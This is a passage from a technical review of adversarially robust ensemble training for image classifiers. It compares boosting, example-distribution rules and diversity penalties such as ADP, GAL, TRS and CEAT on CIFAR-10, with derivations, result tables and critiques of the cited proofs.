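Zhang and colleagues prove that if, for any weighting of the examples, some available model does slightly better than chance, then the ensemble with the largest margin classifies every training picture correctly under every attack within the budget. They also prove that no boosting method can guarantee this from a weaker assumption. Finally, they bound how far MRBoost falls short of the best possible margin after T rounds. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T but grows with the number of pixel values.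 For CIFAR-10 pictures and five models it is in the thousands, and since margins lie between −1 and 1, it is uninformative for an ensemble of practical size.

The version for neural networks departs further from the theory. Drawing examples in proportion to those weights takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues draw pictures uniformly and run an attack to find the worst change to each one. The attack targets the summed scores of all the models so far, including the one in training. Because the draw is uniform, pictures that the ensemble often gets wrong appear no more often than easy ones, and training concentrates on mistakes only through the choice of change. The method is therefore close to ordinary training on ensemble attacks, except that the models train one after another and the earlier ones stay fixed.

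This is compatible with the iGAT finding that assigning examples to the model that does worst on them was the least successful rule. Boosting selects which examples to train on and always gives them to the newest model, whereas iGAT takes its examples from a similar attack on the ensemble and selects which existing model should learn from them.

Zhang and colleagues tested MRBoost with ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each new model started from the parameters of the one before. They compared MRBoost with five ResNet-18 models trained together, with a single ResNet-152, which has slightly more parameters than those five combined, and with RobBoost, an earlier boosting method.

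| Model | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MRBoost, one model | 81.34 | 51.92 |
| MRBoost, two models | 84.97 | 52.97 |
| MRBoost, three models | 85.28 | 53.62 |
| MRBoost, five models | 86.16 | 54.42 |
| RobBoost, five models | 82.78 | 53.28 |
| Five models trained together | 82.61 | 51.73 |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.67 | 52.32 |

Going from one model to five raises clean accuracy by 4.8 points and robust accuracy by 2.5. Adding the second model produces three quarters of the clean gain. With RobBoost, by contrast, going from two models to five raises robust accuracy by 3.2 points but lowers clean accuracy from 85.60% to 82.78%.

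The five models trained together are 3.6 points behind MRBoost on clean images and 2.7 points behind under attack. Part of the gap under attack comes from MRBoost's loss, which adds a term to the cross-entropy that lowers the scores of wrong classes. In a single ResNet-18, this term raised robust accuracy from 50.95% to 51.86% but reduced clean accuracy from 82.06% to 81.13%, so it may explain about a third of the robust gap and none of the clean one. MRBoost also gains a little from starting each model with the previous model's parameters. With random starting parameters, its five models reached 85.35% clean accuracy and 54.13% robust accuracy.

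The table doesn't include five networks trained separately and then averaged. Averaging alone often raises both clean and robust accuracy, so including this comparison would show how much the fifth model gains from training against the other four.

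## The error theory behind assigning examples to the strongest model

Deng and Mu based their distributing rule on a theorem about pairs of similar inputs from different classes. The theorem gives conditions under which two combined models make fewer errors on such pairs, on average, than a single model.

### Why robust models struggle with close pairs

Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss, so that the gradient changes little when the input changes slightly. Deng and Mu measure the remaining curvature as the change in the gradient divided by the size of the change in the input:

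$$\lambda(x,\delta) = \frac{\left\|\nabla \ell(x+\delta) - \nabla \ell(x)\right\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

A flat loss gives an attacker less to exploit. But it can also make a model too slow to change its answer between a picture of a dog and a very similar picture of a cat. Deng and Mu prove a version of this for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Between two inputs x and z, the probability of any class c can change by at most

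$$|h_c(x) - h_c(z)| \le \|x-z\|_2\, B\sqrt{C\,(\tilde\lambda^2 - \xi)}$$

Here C is the number of classes, λ̃ is an upper bound on the curvature, B depends on the network's weights and activations, and ξ is a constant from the proof.

Two examples form an ambiguous pair if they have different labels and are close enough that this limit is at most 1/J, where J is an adjustable number above 2. With J = 3, no class probability can differ by more than a third between the two examples.

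The theorem applies to what Deng and Mu call acceptable classifiers, which meet two conditions on these pairs:

- The classifier is right about each example with probability p, which must be at least 0.425. When it is right, it gives the true class at least 0.5 + 1/J. If it then gives the other example the same label, which is wrong, it does so with a probability of at most 0.5 + 1/J.
- Apart from the true class and the predicted class, no class gets more than (1 − h)/(C − 1), where h is the probability of the predicted class.

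A model can therefore be right about only one example in each pair. Suppose J = 3 and a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the picture of the dog. On the picture of the cat, the probability of "dog" can be lower by at most 1/3, which leaves it at about 0.57 or more, so the model gets the cat wrong.

### How the proof counts errors

A single model's error on a pair is ½ if it gets one example right and 1 if it gets neither. Deng and Mu put the probability of getting neither right at (1 − p)², which makes the expected error

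$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-p)^2\right) + (1-p)^2 = 1 - p + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2$$

For the ensemble, they draw two models independently from the same family. Let q = p − p²/2, which is the probability, on their count, that a model gets one particular example of the pair right. The cases are then:

| What the two models get right | Probability | Error when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Both get the first example | q² | ½ |
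| Both get the second example | q² | ½ |
| A gets the first, B the second | q² | 0 |
| A gets the second, B the first | q² | 0 |
| Anything else | 1 − 4q² | at most 1 |

The ensemble gains from the two cases with zero error, where each model is right about a different example. Deng and Mu illustrate this with two points on a line and two classes. The table gives the probabilities of the true and the wrong class:

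| | First, true | First, wrong | Second, true | Second, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.635 | 0.365 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Each model gets one point wrong, but the average gets both right because the correct model is more confident on each point. The maximum combiner gives the same result.

Adding up the five cases gives an expected error of at most

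$$1 - 3q^2 = 1 - 3p^2 + 3p^3 - \tfrac{3}{4}p^4$$

The single model's error is 1 − q, so the ensemble is certain to do better when q is above one third. A q of one third corresponds to a p of about 0.423, which Deng and Mu round up to 0.425.

| p | One model | Two models, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.745 | 0.805 |
| 0.425 | 0.665 | 0.664 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.578 |

The second figure in the first row is only an upper limit on the ensemble's error, so it doesn't show that the ensemble does worse at p = 0.3. The proof counts an error of 1 in every remaining case, including those where one model gets an example right and the other gets neither right. If the ensemble always followed the correct model in those cases, its error at p = 0.3 would be about 0.56, well below the single model's 0.745. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which has the lower error below the threshold.

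A model can be right about only one example in each pair, so p cannot exceed 0.5 if it is the same for both examples. The theorem therefore applies only when p is between 0.425 and 0.5.

The proof also contains a counting mistake. It uses (1 − p)² for the probability that a model gets neither example right, which treats the two results as independent, although the proof has just shown that a model can't get both right. At p = 0.5, a model always gets exactly one example right, so this probability is zero, not 0.25. The general formula should be 1 − 2p. With this correction, the single model's error becomes 1 − p and the ensemble's is at most 1 − 3p². The theorem becomes stronger, because the threshold drops to one third. At p = 0.5, the single model's error is 0.5 and the ensemble's is at most 0.25.

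The corrected figures also show how much the ensemble's error depends on which pairs each model gets right. With p = 0.5, the error is 0.5 if model B is a copy of model A, the same as for one model. It is 0.25 if the models are independent, and zero if each model is right exactly where the other is wrong.

### From the theorem to the rule

The distributing rule and the penalty on the worst mistake are both meant to make the model that is right more confident than the one that is wrong. In the example above, suppose model A gave the first point's true class only 0.60 and the wrong class 0.40. With model B unchanged, the averages would be 0.485 and 0.515, so the ensemble would get the point wrong. The distributing rule trains A on this point, which can raise its probability for the true class towards 0.90. The penalty instead lowers B's confidence in the wrong class.

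The theorem is a reasonable motivation for the rule but doesn't imply it. It compares models that already meet the conditions and doesn't cover how to train them. It also requires both models to be acceptable, so one could just as well argue for giving more examples to a model that falls short of the threshold. The ablation is better evidence, because the rule beat both random assignment and the opposite rule.

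### Do real ensembles meet the conditions?

The theorem covers two multilayer perceptrons, but Deng and Mu's experiments use eight ResNet-20 models, which have convolutional layers and shortcut connections. Deng and Mu acknowledge this limit and say they are working on extending the theorem to more models and other designs. The result is also an average over a family of classifiers, so a particular pair of models may do worse than a particular single one.

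In their appendix, Deng and Mu check the conditions on trained ensembles. To estimate p, they attack the whole ensemble with PGD and measure how often the base models still classify the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table compares these estimates with the accuracy of the ensembles themselves under PGD:

| Ensemble | Average base model (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 41.92 | 39.63 |
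| ADP with iGAT | 45.98 | 46.27 |
| DVERGE | 46.25 | 41.39 |
| DVERGE with iGAT | 47.82 | 42.53 |
| CLDL | 50.37 | 45.32 |
| CLDL with iGAT | 51.02 | 45.45 |

iGAT raises the estimate of p in all three cases, and it lifts ADP from just below the threshold to above it. But these images are not ambiguous pairs. CLDL's figures are above 50%, which would be impossible on such pairs.

The comparison between the columns is more damaging. In five of the six ensembles, the average base model is right more often than the ensemble, even where the estimate of p is well above 0.425. The appendix doesn't give the PGD settings used for the estimates, so the two columns may not match exactly. The likely reason for the gap is that the theorem compares one model with two on a fixed set of inputs, while an attacker chooses the inputs after seeing the ensemble. PGD looks for changes that make the combined output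 wrong, and some base models still classify the changed inputs correctly. That doesn't make a base model safer on its own, because the attacker would then target it directly.

The theorem also does not distinguish between the average and the maximum, but the maximum was often much less robust in Deng and Mu's tests. Making fewer errors on close pairs therefore does not necessarily mean higher robust accuracy.

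The condition on confidence often fails too. It requires every right answer to have a probability above 0.5. In the ensembles improved with iGAT, 43.6% of right answers had a probability below 0.5 for ADP, 20.1% for DVERGE and 49.5% for CLDL.

Deng and Mu report two indirect checks of the second condition. First, the highest wrong-class probability fell after iGAT. Second, when a model was wrong, the true class got at least an equal share of the probability left over from the predicted class in 69% to 81% of cases. Neither check tests the exact, much stricter limit for right answers. With ten classes, none of the nine wrong ones may get more than a ninth of the remaining probability, so all nine must get exactly the same amount. The proof relies on this limit for the average combiner, but a trained network will practically never satisfy it.

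Deng and Mu measured a curvature of about 0.06 in networks trained with ADP. They don't report B or ξ, so we can't work out how close two images must be to form an ambiguous pair, or whether CIFAR-10 contains any. A model's answers can change quickly even when curvature is low. If the loss rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 1.1, its curvature is zero, but the probability of the true class falls from 0.90 to 0.33. The proof allows for this through ξ, which can be negative and large.

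### What independent errors would give

A more familiar argument for ensembles starts from a majority vote. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, apply it to a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that perform almost equally well on the same task. Suppose an odd number k of these models vote, each fails on an attacked input with probability at most p, and p is below one half. If their failures are independent, the probability that the majority fails is at most

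$$e^{-k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,\|\,p\right)} = \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This limit shrinks exponentially as models are added. At p = 0.3, it is 0.46 for nine models and 0.11 for 25. The exact probability is lower still, at 0.22 for three models and 0.10 for nine.

Unlike Deng and Mu's theorem, this argument covers any odd number of models and needs no assumptions about their design or about pairs of inputs. But it depends heavily on independence, and the results of Bui and colleagues make it possible to test that. When they attacked their two-model ADP ensemble with PGD, one model failed on 62.6% of the altered images and the other on 61.2%. If the failures were independent, both models would fail together on

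$$0.626 \times 0.612 = 38.3\%$$

of the images. In fact, they failed together on 49.5%. On the 10,000 test images, that is about 1,100 more joint failures than independence predicts, far too many to put down to chance. The correlation between the two models' failures is about 0.47, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that they always failed together.

Some images are probably hard for both models, and the attack also searches for changes that fool both. Dependence between models also matters when attackers use an ensemble to create transferable adversarial examples. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) concludes from a theoretical bound that these attacks transfer better when the ensemble's models are more diverse and depend less on one another.

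Hsu and colleagues also prove a limit for correlated failures. If no two models have a correlation above ρ, the limit no longer falls to zero as the ensemble grows but levels off at

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\left(\frac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}{p(1-p)\rho}}$$

With p = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 for a correlation of 0.01 but 0.34 for a correlation of 0.1, which is higher than a single model's failure rate of 0.3. At the correlation of 0.47 measured in the ADP ensemble, the bound would be 0.71. The real failure rate could be much lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees that voting helps.

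The ADP models also violate the other condition, since both fail more than half the time. When models fail that often, majority voting raises the failure rate even if their failures are independent. For example, if three such models each failed independently on 62% of images, their majority vote would fail on about 68%.

But lower correlation doesn't necessarily make an ensemble more robust. The robustness mode of Bui and colleagues withstood the same attack better than ADP, even though the correlation was about 0.78, because its two models failed less often but mostly on the same images.

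## Penalising similarity between base models

A diversity penalty makes the base models less alike, in the hope of making it harder for an attacker to fool enough of them at once. A distributing rule, by contrast, changes which adversarial examples each model learns from.

Suppose three models each assign an image of a dog a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and a successful attack on a model changes these to 0.1 and 0.85. If the attack works on only one model, the averages are 0.57 for dog and 0.35 for cat, and the ensemble still classifies the image correctly. If the same attack works on two models, the averages are 0.33 and 0.60, and the ensemble is wrong. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) explain that each model has its own set of harmful changes, and that an attack on the ensemble has to lie where several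 of these sets overlap.

Measuring the overlap during training would take too much computation, so each penalty uses a substitute. ADP compares the models' predictions, GAL and TRS compare their loss gradients, and CLDL compares both gradients and labels.

### ADP: disagreement about the wrong classes

If a penalty rewarded all disagreement, some models would have to get the answer wrong. ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) avoids this by comparing only the probabilities of the wrong classes, so every model can still favour the right one. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, the loss for one picture is

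$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\left(h^i(x),y\right) - \alpha\,H\left(h(x)\right) - \beta\,\log\det\left(M^{\top}M\right)$$

H is the entropy of the average prediction. Each column of the matrix M holds one model's wrong-class probabilities, rescaled so that their squares sum to 1. The determinant is 0 if two columns are identical and 1 if all the columns are at right angles to each other. For two models, it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the columns.

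Take two models that both give "dog" 0.8 on a picture of a dog, with "cat" and "frog" as the only other classes:

| Model A: cat, frog | Model B: cat, frog | Cosine | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0 | 0.20, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.20, 0 | 0, 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

The log-determinant is zero in the last row, so the term adds nothing to the loss. It is −0.45 in the second row, which adds 0.22 to the loss at β = 0.5, and minus infinity in the first row, which makes the loss infinite.

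Both extra terms need a minus sign. The appendix of Deng and Mu has a plus sign before the log-determinant, and implementing that formula as printed would train the models to become identical.

The number of models cannot exceed the number of wrong classes. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the columns span, and three columns lying in a plane span no volume. With three classes, only two are wrong, so a third model would make the determinant zero whatever it predicted. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and so allows at most nine models. A two-class problem has only one wrong class, so ADP can't work there at all. The ADP paper reports training times for 20 models on CIFAR-10, where the determinant should always be zero, so those times are useful only for estimating how much computation training takes.

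Even below the limit, the models may have little freedom in how they spread probability over the wrong classes. Probabilities can't be negative, so two columns are at right angles only if no wrong class gets probability from both models. With eight models and nine wrong classes, at least seven models would each have to put all their remaining probability on a single wrong class for every pair of columns to be at right angles.

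### Why ADP needs the entropy term

The determinant depends only on how a model divides probability among the wrong classes, not on how much it gives them in total. Without the entropy term, the best solution is therefore the same as in ordinary training, where every model gives the true class a probability of 1. The ADP paper proves this, and also shows what the entropy term does if the networks can fit any function. Every model then gives the true class the same probability p, which satisfies

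$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\log\frac{p\,(C-1)}{1-p}$$

for N models and C classes. The paper's experiments use α = 2. With three models and ten classes, the equation gives p ≈ 0.59. The determinant term then has each model divide the remaining 0.41 among three wrong classes of its own, at about 0.14 each. The division can differ from picture to picture, which is why the method is called adaptive.

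With the same α, p rises to about 0.90 for an ensemble of eight models and ten classes, because the loss adds up eight classification terms but only one entropy term. With three models and 100 classes, p falls to 0.37. A builder who changes the number of models or classes should recalculate α instead of copying it.

With ordinary training on clean images, ADP lowers the clean accuracy of the individual models but slightly raises that of the ensemble. In an ensemble of three ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10, the individual models' average clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.5%, while the ensemble's rose from 93.22% to 93.44%. On CIFAR-100, the individual models lost almost four percentage points and the ensemble gained half a point. ADP increases training time by only about 10%.

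The robustness results looked much more impressive. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. But *TRS* (2021), which introduced the method of that name, measured only 9.0% for ADP at the same budget with 50 steps. Much of the apparent gain probably came from stopping the attack too early.

### GAL: gradients that point in different directions

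A model's loss gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its loss fastest. If two models have gradients in nearly the same direction, a step that harms one will usually harm the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi measure this with the cosine similarity

$$\cos(g_a,g_b) = \frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

where g_a and g_b are the gradients of the two models' losses with respect to the picture. The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The gradient alignment loss, GAL, combines the values for all pairs:

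$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log\sum_{a<b}\exp\left(\cos(g_a,g_b)\right)$$

Training minimises the average classification loss plus λ times GAL, with λ = 0.5 in the experiments.

The exponential concentrates the penalty on the most similar pair. In an ensemble of three models with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first pair accounts for 53% of the sum and each of the others for 24%. Lowering the first cosine therefore reduces GAL more than twice as fast as lowering either of the others.

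Kariyappa and Qureshi ideally want a cosine of −1 between gradients, but this is possible for only two models. If model A's gradient is opposite to both B's and C's, then B's and C's point the same way. For three models, the lowest cosine that all pairs can share is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. For eight models, it is −1/7, not far from a right angle. Bui and colleagues also object that the method is hard to extend beyond two models and unreliable for high-dimensional data.

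GAL also requires a change to the many networks that use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and blocks their gradients. The input gradients then contain many zeros, so the cosine similarity between them provides too little signal for training. Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values.

GAL was designed for attackers who have to rely on transfer, and it was tested only against such attacks. With five ResNet-20 models and a perturbation budget of 0.03, it raised accuracy on transferred PGD examples from 18.7% to 53.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. These results are little evidence of how well GAL works against an attacker who has the ensemble's gradients.

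### TRS: smooth models as well

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a picture. Two models can have gradients at right angles there and still have almost the same decision boundary a short distance away, because the gradients may turn within the attacker's budget. *TRS* therefore adds a second condition, that the models be smooth. Its penalty for a pair of models is

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos(g_a,g_b)\right| + \lambda_b\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le r}\left(\|g_a(\hat{x})\|_2+\|g_b(\hat{x})\|_2\right)$$

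Because of the absolute value, training pushes the models' gradients towards right angles rather than opposite directions, which would make the models contradict each other. For the second term, training finds the point within a radius r of the picture where the gradients are largest and shrinks them there. This directly limits the size of the gradients but only indirectly limits how fast they change. *LOTOS* (2024) describes the method as heuristic.

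A theorem motivates the two terms. For an attack with a straight-line budget ε that tries to push both models to a chosen wrong class, the probability that both are right before the attack and give that class afterwards is at most

$$\frac{R_a+R_b}{m-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

provided the denominator is positive. R is a model's average loss on clean pictures, and m is the smallest loss that either model has on the chosen wrong class before the attack. B is the largest gradient, S the highest cosine between the two models' gradients and β the fastest rate at which a gradient can change. A smaller β means a smoother model.

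Suppose both average losses are 0.05, m = 3 and εB = 1:

| Smoothness, βε² | Cosine, S | Limit on joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | none, because the denominator is zero |

Making the gradients perpendicular instead of identical helps, but for these numbers smoothness matters more. Halving the size of the gradients in the first row would lower the limit to 5.6% even if their directions stayed identical.

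*TRS* concludes that low gradient similarity guarantees low transfer only if the models are also smooth. Its theorem gives an upper limit on transfer, which can be far above the true rate, so it doesn't prove that transfer is high when these conditions aren't met. The proof does not depend on how the attacker found the change to the input, so the limit also covers white-box attacks aimed at both models together. An averaging ensemble can still fail when only one of the models is fooled, if that model is confident enough.

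The experiments support adding the second term. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, with no adversarial training for ADP, GAL or the three versions of TRS:

| Penalty | FGSM, budget 0.02 | 50-step PGD, 0.01 | 50-step PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| TRS, cosine term only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TRS, gradient size at the picture only | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
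| TRS, full | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

(The fourth row keeps the cosine term but shrinks the gradients only at the original picture, without searching around it.)

With the cosine term alone, the ensemble beats full TRS under the one-step attack but fails completely under PGD. The models' gradients are dissimilar at the original image, but after a few steps the attacker finds a direction that works against every model.

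Full TRS is still weak against larger perturbations, with only 15.1% accuracy at 0.02. It was also the least robust of the six defences in Deng and Mu's AutoAttack tests. The TRS paper calls the loss of clean accuracy negligible, but in Deng and Mu's tests the TRS ensemble's clean accuracy was about ten points lower than that of an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-20 models.

### CLDL and joint gradient regularisation

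CLDL (conditional label dependency learning) combines the two approaches. As Deng and Mu describe it, each base model trains on soft labels, which give some probability to classes that resemble the true one. One term rewards differences between the models' soft labels after removing the largest entry from each, and another penalises the cosine similarity of the models' gradients, as GAL does. In Deng and Mu's CIFAR-10 tests with averaged outputs, CLDL had slightly higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than ADP.

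Joint gradient regularisation, which Dabouei and colleagues proposed in 2020, also spreads out the directions of the models' gradients. It balances the gradients' sizes too, so that no single model contributes most of the ensemble's vulnerability.

All the gradient methods take more computation than ADP because training has to differentiate the gradients to reduce a penalty on them. TRS also has to search around every image.

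### Adding a penalty to adversarial training

Most of these penalties first appeared as alternatives to adversarial training. Evidence so far is mixed on whether they help an ensemble that already trains on adversarial examples.

Huang and colleagues report the worst result. Their own method has two parts. Self-unlearning pushes a model's confidence back down once it becomes too sure of an example. Peer alignment trains each model to match the combined prediction of the others on adversarial examples, which is close to the opposite of a diversity penalty. In one experiment they replaced peer alignment with ADP. The table gives results for three ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy averaged over PGD, a version of PGD with momentum, and AutoAttack:

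| Training | Clean (%) | Average robust (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 76.7 | 49.4 | 48.9 |
| Self-unlearning only | 78.4 | 54.4 | 52.0 |
| Self-unlearning and ADP | 71.3 | 45.0 | 44.6 |
| Self-unlearning and peer alignment | 78.0 | 54.8 | 53.5 |

Adding ADP to self-unlearning lowers clean accuracy by 7.1 points and robust accuracy by 9.4 points. The combination is also worse than plain adversarial training, by 5.4 points in clean accuracy and an average of 4.4 points in robust accuracy. The first comparison is the fairer test of ADP because both ensembles use self-unlearning.

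The combination may be unusually harmful because self-unlearning already limits the models' confidence and ADP's entropy term lowers it further. The table includes only one ADP setting, and a smaller weight might do less damage. Huang and colleagues say that diversity penalties also sometimes made adversarially trained ensembles less robust in their other tests.

Bui and colleagues found smaller and more favourable effects. They compared ADP with plain ensemble training, using adversarial examples for both. Each cell shows percent accuracy without ADP, then with it. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100.

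| Images | Base models | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 ResNets | 85.3 → 85.3 | 42.8 → 44.2 | 18.5 → 17.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 ResNets | 86.1 → 86.2 | 43.8 → 45.1 | 18.4 → 17.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 plain CNNs | 76.0 → 75.9 | 39.7 → 42.2 | 25.0 → 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 plain CNNs | 76.7 → 76.6 | 40.8 → 43.9 | 25.5 → 28.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 plain CNNs | 41.4 → 48.0 | 29.7 → 30.9 | 15.1 → 14.8 |
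| CIFAR-100 | 3 plain CNNs | 40.8 → 52.6 | 32.8 → 36.2 | 15.8 → 23.0 |

(The plain CNNs are small convolutional networks without the shortcut connections of a ResNet.)

ADP raises accuracy under PGD in all six cases but under AutoAttack in only two, possibly because the penalty makes the gradients less useful to PGD without removing many adversarial examples. But the AutoAttack figures come from only 1,000 images, so the standard error of a difference is nearly two points if the samples are independent. The fall from 18.4% to 17.6% is a difference of only eight images, and even the rise from 25.5% to 28.1% could be due to chance. Only the 7.2-point gain on CIFAR-100 clearly exceeds the sampling error.

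Clean accuracy rose even more, by 11.8 points, which looks suspicious. Without ADP, the three CNNs together had 40.8% clean accuracy, exactly the same as a single one in the same tests, although adding two networks should have helped at least a little.

A likely explanation is that the plain ensemble trains as one model with a shared loss, while ADP gives each model its own classification loss and adds a diversity penalty. Jeffares and colleagues found that separate losses alone greatly improved clean accuracy in ordinary training, so ADP's advantage may come from the separate losses rather than the penalty. Bui and colleagues trained three CNNs with separate attacks and losses but no diversity penalty, and this ensemble beat ADP by about three points under AutoAttack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

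The ADP paper used a better control, since its baseline also has separate losses. Adding ADP to PGD training raised robust accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% at a budget of 0.02, but the test attack had only ten steps. The paper also gives no clean accuracy for these ensembles, so the gain may have come with a loss of clean accuracy.

The closest evidence on GAL comes from a test with a kind of adversarial training that takes less compute, because its training examples come from one-step attacks on a fixed, separately trained model. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that adding GAL to five ResNet-20 models raised accuracy on transferred PGD examples from 65.9% to 71.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 84.7%. In an ensemble that mixed network designs, GAL raised accuracy on the PGD examples by 1.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

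In Li and colleagues' comparison, ADP, GAL and TRS all scored more than ten points lower under PGD than the baseline without penalties, though their training schedules also differed.

### Low loss against high diversity

Adversarial training can make the models more alike, because it leaves them fewer features to rely on. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, the inputs have one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak ones, which an attacker can reverse. Two linear models that use only the strong feature have 95% accuracy under attack, but their gradients are parallel. If the first model is fixed, the second model's gradient can be at right angles to the first's only if the second model gives the strong feature no weight. The second model then depends entirely on the weak features and is nearly always wrong under attack.

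Real images contain more than one robust feature, so some diversity should be possible without such a loss. The useful amount of diversity depends on how many different robust features the networks can learn, and small networks may learn too few to divide between the networks in the ensemble.

ADP's entropy term conflicts more directly with the classification loss. Adversarial examples already lower the models' confidence in the true class. The classification loss pushes that class's probability up, but the entropy term rewards a flatter average prediction and so pushes that probability down once the true class is the most likely one.

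The determinant term doesn't directly reduce the true-class probability, but it can still use up model capacity. If an altered image of a dog looks somewhat like a cat, "cat" is the natural second choice for every model. The penalty trains some models to rank "frog" or "ship" second instead, and each of these models has to learn this with the same parameters it uses to recognise dogs. Deng and Mu suggest that iGAT improves so much on ADP because ADP leaves each base model good at only some classes. They think this also hurts ADP on CIFAR-100, which has more classes.

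### When a penalty is worth trying

A diversity penalty best suits an ensemble that faces mostly transferred attacks and can't lose much clean accuracy. ADP is the easiest to try, and with ordinary training it did not reduce the ensemble's clean accuracy. There is more direct evidence that GAL helps against transferred examples, but it lowered the clean accuracy of Kariyappa and Qureshi's ResNets by about five points. DVERGE, which trains the models on one another's weaknesses, is a strong alternative in this setting.

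If the attacker may have access to the models, adversarial training should come first, with a separate loss for each base model. A similarity penalty is then worth testing at a low weight, preferably with at least three models, because Bui and colleagues saw no gain against AutoAttack with two. Larger networks might have the capacity to learn different robust features, but none of these experiments tests that.

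A similarity penalty should be tested against the same ensemble trained with the same attacks but with the penalty weight set to zero, using AutoAttack on the full test set. If the penalty raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, it should also give a better trade-off than raising the weight on the robustness term in TRADES.

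## Penalising unstable, mistaken or overconfident predictions, and setting the weights

A diversity penalty compares the base models with one another. Other penalties apply to one model at a time, when its output changes under attack, or when it misclassifies a clean image or is more confident than it needs to be. Researchers developed most of these for single networks, and TRADES is the best-known example. Two ensemble methods from 2025, CEAT and AUTE, adapt them by making each model's loss depend partly on the other models' predictions.

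### CEAT: stronger penalties where the other models disagree

Li and colleagues designed CEAT (collaborative ensemble adversarial training) mainly for ensembles of three. Suppose models B and C disagree about an altered picture, and only one is right. Model A then has the deciding vote, whereas it can rarely change the result when B and C agree. CEAT therefore penalises A more heavily on pictures where B and C disagree, and applies the same rule to B and C.

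The method adds two penalties to ordinary training on ensemble attacks. The loss for model A is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\ell\left(h^A(\tilde{x}),y\right) + \lambda\, e^{\lambda\left|h^B_y(x)-h^C_y(x)\right|}\left\|h^A(x)-\mathbf{y}\right\|^2\\
&\quad + \mu\, e^{\mu\left|h^B_y(\tilde{x})-h^C_y(\tilde{x})\right|}\left\|h^A(\tilde{x})-h^A(x)\right\|^2
\end{aligned}$$

where x is the clean picture, x̃ the altered one, and **y** a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The term with λ penalises A's error on the clean picture. The term with μ penalises the distance between A's outputs before and after the attack. Both weights appear twice, once in front of the exponential and once inside it.

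With μ = 5, if B's and C's probabilities for the true class differ by 0.1, the distance penalty is multiplied by 5 × e^0.5, or 8.2. If they differ by 0.8, it is multiplied by 5 × e^4, or 273, which is 33 times as large. With μ = 1, the factors would be 1.1 and 2.2. Raising μ therefore strengthens the penalty everywhere but concentrates it on the few pictures where B and C differ most.

The penalty can easily outweigh the classification loss. Suppose A gives "dog" and "cat" 0.9 and 0.1 on a clean picture of a dog, and 0.6 and 0.4 after the attack. The squared distance is 0.18 and the cross-entropy on the altered picture is 0.51. At μ = 5, the penalty is 1.5 if B and C differ by 0.1 and 49 if they differ by 0.8. In a batch with 100 pictures where they differ by 0.1 and one where they differ by 0.8, that one picture would account for a quarter of the total penalty.

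Li and colleagues first tried a weight that switched on or off depending on whether B and C were both right or both wrong. Robustness improved but training slowed, which they attribute to the sudden jump in the loss whenever an image changed group. The exponential weight changes smoothly. With four models, disagreement between two of them raises the weight for the other two.

### Why stability costs clean accuracy

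TRADES usually measures the change in a model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CEAT uses squared distance, following Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022). They argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual robust loss demands too much, because it trains a model to give the original picture's label everywhere within the budget, even where the true class probabilities have changed.

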